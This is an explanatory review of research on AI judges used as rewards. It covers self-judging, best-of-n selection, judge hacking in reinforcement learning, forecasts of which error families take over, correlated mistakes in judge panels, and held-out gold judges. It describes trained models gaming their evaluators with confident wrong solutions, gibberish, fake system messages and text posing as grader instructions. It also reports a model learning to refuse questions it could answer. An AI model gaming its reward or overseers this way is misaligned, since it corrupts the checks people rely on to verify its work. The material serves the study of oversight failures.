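### Choosing the best of sixteen programs

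Selection without any training had a similar effect. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The same model judged the programs by reading them, and unit tests that it never saw checked whether they worked.

With a single program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the tests. When the program the judge rated highest out of 16 was chosen instead, acceptance rose to about 88%, but the share that passed rose only to 29%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy therefore grew from 20 points to 59.

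This is a poor result for 16 times the computation, and worse than the judge's average accuracy suggests. In a separate audit of single programs, the judge accepted 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. A judge can reach such rates by telling easy problems from hard ones, but that doesn't help it choose among 16 programs for the same problem. The results are consistent with this explanation, though Zhou doesn't test it.

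Other judges then graded the same 1,920 programs. The gap was 38 points when Qwen3-8B did the selecting and 52 when Gemma did. With Llama, the gap depended on the prompt, at −11 points with a strict one and +72 with a lenient one. The negative gap doesn't mean that Llama judged well, because in the audit of single programs a strict prompt made it reject 90% of the correct programs along with all the wrong ones.

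In a smaller experiment, another model, Ministral-3-8B, judged its own answers to 30 competition mathematics problems. When it chose from 16 answers, the gap was 35 points. This result is much less reliable because about a fifth of the answers had hit the length limit and about a third contained no readable final answer.

### Why the model was so often wrong

An accuracy of 20% is surprisingly low for these models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a GSM8K score of 87.79% for the 4-billion-parameter base model, which hasn't had the later training that makes it an assistant. Zhou kept accuracy low by switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning and requiring a reply with two fields, the final answer and the working, listed in that order. A model that fills them in that order must give its answer before working it out. It then writes the working to justify the answer it has already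 given, which tends to produce persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

When Zhou let the models reason, the gap on GSM8K was small. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it works them out, so the gap can't exceed about 7 points. Suppressing the reasoning simulates tasks that are too hard for the model even when it can reason. The programming experiment is more natural in this respect, because the model could reason freely and still failed most of the problems.

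The effect also varied with the questions and the model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, acceptance did not exceed accuracy, although Zhou cites it as evidence that the weakness extends beyond mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on its own verdicts, showed a weaker effect than Qwen. Before training, it accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B.

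With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, three of five training runs showed the effect. In those three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and the false positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. All five runs began with the same model and differed only in their random seed, so whether the model learns to exploit the judge's weakness depends partly on chance. The errors also transferred to Qwen3-4B, whose false positive rate on Gemma's answers rose from 35% to over 60% in the two affected runs that Zhou checked and stayed low in the unaffected one.

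### A similar experiment with written-out solutions

If the result depended on making the model answer before working through the problem, it should weaken when the model writes out its solution first. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), another single-author preprint, tested this on GSM8K. The trained models were even smaller, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and initially solved 33% and 61% of the test problems. The judges were separate models that didn't change during training.

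Across 12 combinations of model and judge, no average gain in accuracy exceeded 4 points at any stage. The judge's acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, OLMo-2, eventually accepted 99% of the smaller model's wrong answers, and that model's accuracy fell to 2%. Zhou's models, by contrast, had kept their initial accuracy.

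Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance. The smaller model's lack of improvement may therefore have little to do with the judge.

A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong solution to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 had a badly set up calculation, 54 an arithmetic slip and 28 a misreading of the problem.

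The check against ground truth was also slightly imperfect. Five of the 220 answers were correct but were marked wrong because the program that extracted the final number picked out the wrong one. Four more followed a reasonable reading of the problem that differed from the one in the answer key. These are too few to explain the results, but such cases matter more for strong judges because they make up a larger share of those judges' apparent mistakes.

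Some judges also accepted unfinished answers. One small judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that had been cut off at the length limit. This may be relevant to Zhou's Gemma runs, where the share of truncated answers rose from 14% to over 40% only in the three runs that showed the effect.

Wang found less transfer than Zhou's account would suggest, but the two studies largely agree about Llama, and Zhou's stronger transfer comes from other judges. Wang gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the errors that the Qwen judges had accepted, and measured the share of errors Llama would previously have rejected that it now accepted. For errors selected by the two stronger Qwen judges, this was between 7% and 36%. For those selected by the weakest, it was 5% with one model, and with the other model Llama became slightly stricter. The same calculation on Zhou's figures gives 17% for Llama, compared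 with 65% for Gemma and 73% for the model's own judge.

### When a model's own verdicts help

Accuracy stayed flat for Zhou's models, but *RLSR* (2025) reports that models trained on their own grades made substantial gains on arithmetic puzzles and integration problems, with results approaching those of training against a formal checker. A model whose reasoning is intact may already produce many right answers that it can identify with its own verdicts, whereas Zhou's models produced few to begin with.

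These gains can be temporary. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for giving whichever answer was most common among its own 32 attempts. At its peak, the model's accuracy on held-out tests was about double its starting level. On one set of training problems, however, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. The reward rose because the attempts now always agreed with one another, and it measured only that agreement.

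*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model whose rewards came from its own answers to questions about its work. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse. This can't have corrected each error individually, but it may have been enough because habits that earned high ratings on other questions earned lower ratings on these, and the model couldn't distinguish these questions from the rest.

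### Which errors carry over to new questions

Zhou and Wang both found the accepted errors on problems that the models had not trained on, so the models must have learned something general about which errors a judge accepts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found much less of this generalization with factual questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer from memory or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge that had trained a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so only about 9% of the effect carried over.

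The kind of task may explain the difference. Learning to give the wrong capital for one country doesn't teach a model anything it can use for another, but a model that learns to write a confident solution with a faulty step can do this for any word problem. Yue and Vance also found that the form of an answer carries over. In all eight runs, a grader that rewarded long answers made the model give longer answers to new questions.

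A judge's doubt about a whole kind of question did carry over. The training set contained 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, that a Llama model had answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it had previously known and that were not in the training set. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

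Refusals to answer questions the model can answer are also selected errors, and they are hard to detect. A reader who sees "I don't know" can't tell that the model could have answered. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate don't reveal these errors either, because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds.

A panel of judges would not have caught the problem. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Models trained with the answer key refused to name at most 2%.

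## Forecasting which of a judge's mistakes training will find

Anyone who had seen which answers Yue and Vance's strict judge rejected could have guessed which questions the model would stop answering. More generally, if training selects the errors that an evaluator accepts, measuring the evaluator's blind spots before training should predict which errors will become common.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with predictions recorded before training. They found that they needed to know both the judge's blind spots and how often the *policy*, the model being trained, already made each kind of error.

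### Exposure

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved mathematics problems, and an AI judge's verdict was its only reward. Unlike the judge in Zhou's self-play experiment, these judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. Even so, some accept responses that contain no answer.

Lyu and colleagues sorted such responses into 14 families, from stray symbols and gibberish to bare claims of being correct and text disguised as instructions to the grader. A response belonged to a family only if that pattern dominated it, which excluded honest attempts with a wrong number. Almost any human reader would notice these errors, so the study tests whether selection is predictable, not whether the selected errors are hard to detect.

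For each family, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted a typical example as the answer to 471 problems. They also sampled the policy 4,000 times on each set of training problems to find out how often it produced the family. If $p$ is that frequency, $f$ is the judge's false positive rate for the family, and the policy writes 256 responses per training step, then

$$\text{exposure}=256\,p\,f.$$

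This is the expected number of rewarded responses from the family per step when training starts. It depends on both how common the errors are and how likely they are to pass. In the earlier example of a hundred outputs, hidden errors were a third as common as plain ones but nine times as likely to pass, so the evaluator accepted three times as many hidden errors.

The policy hardly ever produced these families of errors on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples from the families. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies, so a family's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. Because the errors were planted, the study can't show how often they would arise naturally.

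### Which family took over first

In the 33 main runs with planted families, four judges each trained all three starting policies on hard problems and again on easy ones, and three held-out judges each trained them on hard problems only. Lyu and colleagues counted a takeover when a family's share of wrong but accepted test outputs had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

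In all 12 runs that had a takeover, the first family to take over was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's false positive rate and the policy's starting frequency. The family with the highest false positive rate took over first in six of these runs, and the family with the highest starting frequency did so in two. In five runs, the first family to take over ranked highest on neither factor.

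The false positive rate does better on a different test, which compares a random family that took over with a random one that didn't, both drawn from the runs with the four main judges. The family that took over had the higher exposure in 97% of such pairs and the higher false positive rate in 94%. Knowing the judge's weaknesses therefore helps a lot in separating dangerous families from harmless ones, but much less in predicting which family will win.

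One of the four main judges, xVerify, a small model trained to check answers, served as a control. It accepted each family on at most 0.4% of problems. No takeover occurred in its six runs, or in three extra runs that paired the most vulnerable judge with a policy that had no planted families.

In the runs with the four main judges, no family with an exposure below 1.92 took over. This threshold predicted takeovers in six of the nine runs with held-out judges, and five of them happened. It also correctly predicted no takeover in the other three runs.

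All 12 takeovers came from just three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with six new starting policies. Each had only two planted families, chosen so that exposure favoured one and a single factor favoured the other. The family with the higher exposure won all six times. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Family with the higher exposure | Its rival | Predicted step | Actual step |
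|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority: 2.1% of responses, accepted 61% of the time, exposure 3.3 | Empty explanations: 0.6%, accepted 90%, exposure 1.4 | 82 | 60 |
| Stray symbols: 2.5%, accepted 69%, exposure 4.3 | Openings with nothing after them: 0.7%, accepted 86%, exposure 1.5 | 62 | 40 |
| Empty explanations: 1.4%, accepted 90%, exposure 3.2 | Fake system messages: 1.9%, accepted 30%, exposure 1.4 | 84 | 60 |

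The predicted steps come from a formula fitted to the main runs, in which a family with exposure $x$ takes over at about step

$$t\approx\frac{281}{x^{1.03}}.$$

This roughly means that a takeover requires about 280 rewards at the starting rate. The actual number of rewards was higher because training makes a rewarded family more common.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a 90% window with each prediction. The takeover fell inside the window in all nine later runs where they had named the right family, but the windows are wide. The one for the first row of the table runs from step 44 to step 153. All six takeovers in the two-family runs also came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

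### Predictions that failed

Among the held-out judges, the forecast failed in one run that had an exposure of 2.74 but no takeover. In four runs, the researchers automatically rejected one family, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which family would take over next in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted family 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's responses overall. That family stayed rare, and the one ranked third took over.

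The threshold also failed on easy problems, where families with exposures of up to 9.4 never took over. The likely reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which has the policy answer each problem eight times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group, an accepted response receives a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore got a push of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A family that passes half the time scores above average on hard problems and below average on easy ones. The two sets of problems came largely from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

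Exposure also predicts only the first takeover. Six runs had a later one, always by a family that the judge accepted more often than the first winner. In three of the two-family runs, the rival had displaced the winner by step 300, though the rival's starting exposure was below 1.5. Once a family fills most of the policy's outputs, the average acceptance rate approaches that family's own rate, and only a family with a higher rate can still gain. How often the policy makes each error at the start thus largely determines which one spreads first, while the judge's false positive rate has more influence over which one lasts.

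The direct test of whether planting more examples causes more takeovers was inconclusive. Across the four main judges, there were no takeovers at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest (p = 0.056). The two-family runs are better evidence that frequency matters.

### Whether a more capable judge resists longer

Choosing a more accurate judge can make exploitation more likely. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to check mathematics answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. A policy trained against the fine-tuned model learned to exploit it, while a policy trained against the original model did not.

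When Lyu and colleagues reran both judges, the fine-tuned one was right on 98% of ordinary answers and the original on 93%. But on hard problems, takeovers occurred in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in only one with the original. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the families on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original, a weakness that a test of ordinary answers can't reveal.

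Wang examined ordinary wrong solutions instead and asked what determines how fast and how far they spread. It could be the judge's own ability or the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) suggest it is the gap, writing in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

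Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. When they weakened the judge further, by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the model learned to exploit it sooner. But they trained the same model in both cases, so weakening the judge also widened the gap in ability between model and judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the exploitation came sooner because the judge was weaker or because the gap was wider.

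Wang tried to separate them by varying both models. He measured a judge's ability by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer from the policy above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap compares this with the policy's accuracy on a log-odds scale:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}.$$

If the gap between the judge and the policy determines how quickly training finds the judge's mistakes, a judge with a larger lead should stay reliable at least as long as one with a smaller lead. Wang chose two pairs of runs in advance to test this. The last two columns of the table cover the kind of wrong answers the judge would have rejected before training.

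| Policy and judge | Judge's lead (gap) | Judge's AUC | Steps until it accepts half | Share it accepts late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |

In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and accepted more errors in the end. This counts against the gap explanation, but each combination had only two to four runs.

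Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUC went with fewer accepted errors late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the gap, the correlation was −0.30, and the interval included zero. Neither measure reliably predicted the pace. Because there were only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus one of two constants. This makes the explanations hard to separate, so Wang leaves the question open. Only one combination had a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues remains largely untested.

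Wang's result is compatible with the failure of the fine-tuned verifier because the two accuracy tests covered different errors. Wang tested each judge on the policy's own wrong solutions, and training then produced more solutions of that kind. The fine-tuned verifier was also tested on ordinary answers, but training produced text that such a test rarely contains. A judge's accuracy on a test shows how well it detects the kinds of errors in that test, but training may produce other kinds.

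Wang also ran a blind test of whether measurements taken before training can predict how far a judge will be fooled. He compared eight candidate measures with three simpler ones on eight combinations of policy and judge, and locked in the best candidate before training against three new judges. That candidate had correlated with the outcome at 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. On the new judges it ordered two of the three pairs correctly, while AUC ordered all three and had about half the average error. A random guess would order three judges perfectly one time in six, so the test can't establish that AUC is better. It does suggest that the winning candidate had partly fitted the noise in the first eight results. (Wang discloses that an AI model did all the computation and wrote the manuscript under his direction.)

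Earlier findings on size also conflict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters stopped benefiting from a fixed reward model after drifting about equally far from their starting point, though a footnote adds that this contradicts other internal findings. Wang notes that the same paper found larger reward models hold up better, while Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents can exploit a flawed reward more, sometimes suddenly. In Wang's runs, the larger judge within each model family accepted fewer errors late in training, but size did not predict this well across families. With the smaller policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the errors they would once have rejected.

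### Auditing an evaluator before using it

A judge's blind spot affects training only if the policy can produce outputs that fall in it. A list of everything the judge wrongly accepts is not enough to predict what training will produce, because the policy may never write the kind of error the judge accepts most readily.

An auditor can do without such a list by sampling the policy, running the evaluator on the samples, and checking the accepted ones against ground truth. This measures both factors at once and can reveal errors nobody thought to list. Zhang (2026) did this with a test suite as the evaluator in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a single-author preprint on small programming models. Before training, he drew 16 programs per task from the model. He then calculated what share of the programs that passed the ordinary tests failed a much larger set.

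This share predicted where training would reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger tests, compared with 2% on the other 173. When Zhang reviewed all the failing programs that had earned a reward, about half were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger tests, so even tests used as ground truth need to be reviewed for errors.

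However, the audit did not predict harm. The share of rewarded programs that failed stayed at about 15% throughout training, and on new tasks the model scored only 0.2 points lower than one trained on the larger tests. One likely reason is that a wrong program usually passes only the tests for its own task, whereas one of Lyu and colleagues' empty responses can be accepted on almost any problem. An auditor should therefore worry most about errors that would be accepted on almost any task.

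It is harder to predict when training will find a mistake than which mistake it will find, because the timing also depends on how the developer trains. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Policies that exploited the loopholes more often at the start did not always reach a 50% exploitation rate sooner. Changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate changed when the same starting policy reached that rate. Lyu and colleagues' formula probably worked as well as it did because their main runs all used the same settings.

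Deng and colleagues built a simulator that accounts for these settings. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they used it to predict when exploitation would typically begin in eight new training set-ups for a larger model, with an error of about 11%. The simulator needs example runs in which exploitation has already occurred, and a way of detecting it, so it can't predict the exploitation of a loophole nobody has seen.

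Sampling the policy also misses rare errors. If a family never appears in 4,000 responses, its true frequency is almost certainly below 0.075%, which in Lyu and colleagues' set-up means an exposure of at most 0.19. That is reassuring for a run of 300 steps but less so for a much longer one. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 65% chance of containing no member of any family. The timing formula would put a takeover at that rate more than 10,000 steps away, even with a judge that accepted every such response, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data behind the formula.

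Fixing one weakness at a time may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the family that the judge accepted most readily, and the same family won as before. In the other two, they blocked the previous winner, which delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps, and a different family won. Since training also changes which errors the policy makes, an auditor would have to repeat the sampling during training to predict the next takeover.

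## Do panels and held-out judges make independent mistakes?

A developer who can't fix every blind spot in one evaluator might add others, hoping they catch what the first one misses. If nine judges each accept a wrong answer 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all nine will accept it about once in 50,000 times. That figure depends on independence, an assumption software engineers were already testing in the 1980s.

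### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming* is a way of making software more reliable. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. The method used to be too expensive for most projects, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write extra versions cheaply.

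*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

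Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of a single such input in the million tested would have been about 1 in 5,300 if the failures were independent. Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

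Knight and Leveson had suspected that people who work alone still make mistakes in the same places, for instance when a value lies exactly on a limit. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Working independently therefore doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

The researchers also tried to avoid creating shared faults through their own checks. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests before it entered the experiment, because a common set could have removed the same faults from every program and left the same ones behind. They also compared outputs with those of the gold program. In two earlier experiments, researchers had instead assumed that two versions were right whenever they agreed, so they could have missed any fault that both versions shared.

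### Nine judges, about two votes

AI judges' mistakes are correlated too. In the single-author preprint *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority.

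Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we could multiply these rates and expect all nine to be wrong on 0.04 pairs. They were all wrong on 51. They were also all right on 290, ten times as many as independence predicts.

Kohli summarises this overlap with the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 1 if they always err on the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average over all pairs of judges was 0.391. To translate this into votes, suppose that each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that every two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

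$$\frac{1}{J^2}\Bigl(J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Bigr)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

The average of $M$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/M$. The number of *effective votes* is the $M$ that makes the two equal:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18.$$

As $J$ grows, the number of effective votes approaches $1/\rho$, or about 2.6, so a panel of similar judges would never match three independent ones, however large it was. Five judges provide 90% of the effective votes that nine do.

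The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A panel of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On two other sentence tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a developer would need ground truth to know which judge was best. Kohli tried more elaborate voting methods, such as giving accurate judges more weight. Those that consistently helped closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

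Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it would have been if their mistakes were independent. Of their 319 unanimous verdicts, 29 (9%) were wrong, compared with a predicted 0.02% under independence. Every judge was also wrong on another 22 pairs, where they split between the two wrong labels, so disagreement did not guarantee that at least one judge was right.

These figures may overstate how many real mistakes the judges share. Kohli deliberately made a third of the pairs ones that people disagreed on strongly, and for those the majority label is not clearly correct. In about half of the cases where every judge was wrong, the judges had seen a contradiction and the human majority hadn't. The models may use "contradiction" more broadly than people do. However, the effective number of votes was also about two (1.99) on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies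 and the right choice is fixed in advance. The human labels therefore can't explain the whole effect.

By a similar calculation, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. People had an advantage because the correct answer was the one most human labelers chose.

### Why models make the same mistakes

The overlap extends beyond these nine models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Kohli reports that on some benchmarks the models in that study agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Two models that erred at random on a four-option question would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time.

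Kohli's data suggest that choosing judges from different developers does little to make their mistakes independent. Pairs of judges from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel's effective votes fell to 1.93. More accurate judges make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes tend to be on the same hard items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern.

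The judges' mistakes might overlap because some items are hard, as the student programmers' mistakes did on hard parts of the specification. Kohli tested this by sorting the pairs into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with ten groups. But items that are hard for language models needn't be hard for people, so the test can't rule out that the judges' mistakes overlap on items that only models find hard. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.46.

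Similar training is another likely cause of shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that judges often come from related data, architectures and preference labels, so they can share the errors that optimisation finds.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Afrin and Shihab analyse judges that give scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. In the simplest version of their model, judge $j$'s error on an answer is the sum of a shared part $c$, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part $u_j$, which is unrelated to the others. For a panel that averages $J$ scores,

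$$\text{variance of the panel's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging reduces the individual part but not the shared part. Disagreement, the spread of the judges' scores around their average, depends only on the individual part. The table applies the formulas to two invented panels of nine judges, each of whom has a total error variance of 1.

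| Panel | Shared part | Individual part | Variance of the panel's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mostly individual errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Judges on the second panel disagree nine times as much as those on the first, but their average score is far more accurate. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore choose the less accurate panel.

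The size of the shared error can't be determined from the scores alone. Suppose every judge gives an answer 9 out of 10. The answer may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and have a flaw that raises every judge's score by 4. The scores are the same in both cases, and grading more answers doesn't distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, you can subtract any amount from the shared error and add it to the answers' assumed quality without changing any score. Separating the two requires outside information about quality, which they call an anchor.

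In practice the anchor is often a single stronger judge, whose own mistakes distort the measurement. If it underrates an answer, every panel member appears to overrate that answer by the same amount, so independent noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. For the same reason, any oddity in Kohli's human majority labels counts as a shared error of all nine judges.

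Two anchors can solve this if their errors are unrelated, because multiplying the two sets of measured errors and averaging the products then cancels out the noise. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a held-out judge. Two AI judges are a doubtful choice. When the researchers compared two from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. The negative correlation means that at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended questions.

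### How much selection a panel can withstand

A shared error matters most when something searches for it. When a panel's average score picks the best of $K$ answers to a question, Afrin and Shihab show that it will overstate the quality of the chosen answer, on average, by at most

$$\bar b+\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

Here $\bar b$ is an error that the panel makes equally on every answer, so it can't affect which one wins. The spread of the panel's remaining errors is described by $v$. The formula assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$, so the chance that one answer's error exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$. With $K$ answers, the chance that any error exceeds $t$ is at most $Ke^{-t^2/2v}$, which becomes small only once $t$ passes $\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

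The next table gives the limit without $\bar b$, in units of one judge's standard deviation. The middle column uses Kohli's average correlation for illustration, although that correlation comes from right-or-wrong verdicts.

| Answers drawn | One judge | Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 2.52 | 1.24 |

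The limit grows slowly with $K$, but the correlated panel doesn't lower it much. Nine such judges choosing among 100 answers have the same limit as one judge choosing among about eight.

This is an upper limit, and the real overstatement may be far smaller. But if the judges share a blind spot, large errors may be much more common than a bell curve with a small $v$ allows, and a $v$ big enough to cover them makes the limit too loose to be useful. The limit also does not cover ordinary training, in which the model keeps moving towards whatever the panel overrates. This happened to Zhou's unanimous panel, which accepted far more wrong answers once it was used as the reward.

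When Afrin and Shihab tested real judges, the panel helped a little. Five judges scored 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. A tiny model wrote the answers, and 3% of them were correct. On the 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score was correct 10% of the time. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the panel also overrated its choices less. But about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel usually failed to pick a correct answer when there was one. Four more elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest score or penalising disagreement, were not measurably better than averaging. In a separate test, a panel of four judges provided about 1.5 effective votes.

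Earlier work on ensembles, or panels of reward models, had reached a similar conclusion. Afrin and Shihab report that Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles often reduce the exploitation of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles more useful when the members already differed before they learned from preference labels. But the members all shared some failures, which training could still exploit.

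### What a held-out judge can reveal

A developer can instead keep one judge out of training and compare its scores with those of the judge used in training. Researchers call the training judge's score the *proxy* score and the held-out judge's score the *gold* score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of reward models, made this comparison well known. In that study, the gold score rose and then fell as the system optimised the proxy score. The gold score came from a second reward model, which stood in for human judgment and counted as correct by definition. More recent studies use stronger AI judges as the gold standard, and these can be wrong.

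Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, held back a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions that each came with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others.

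Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The share also rose by about 25 points when larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions.

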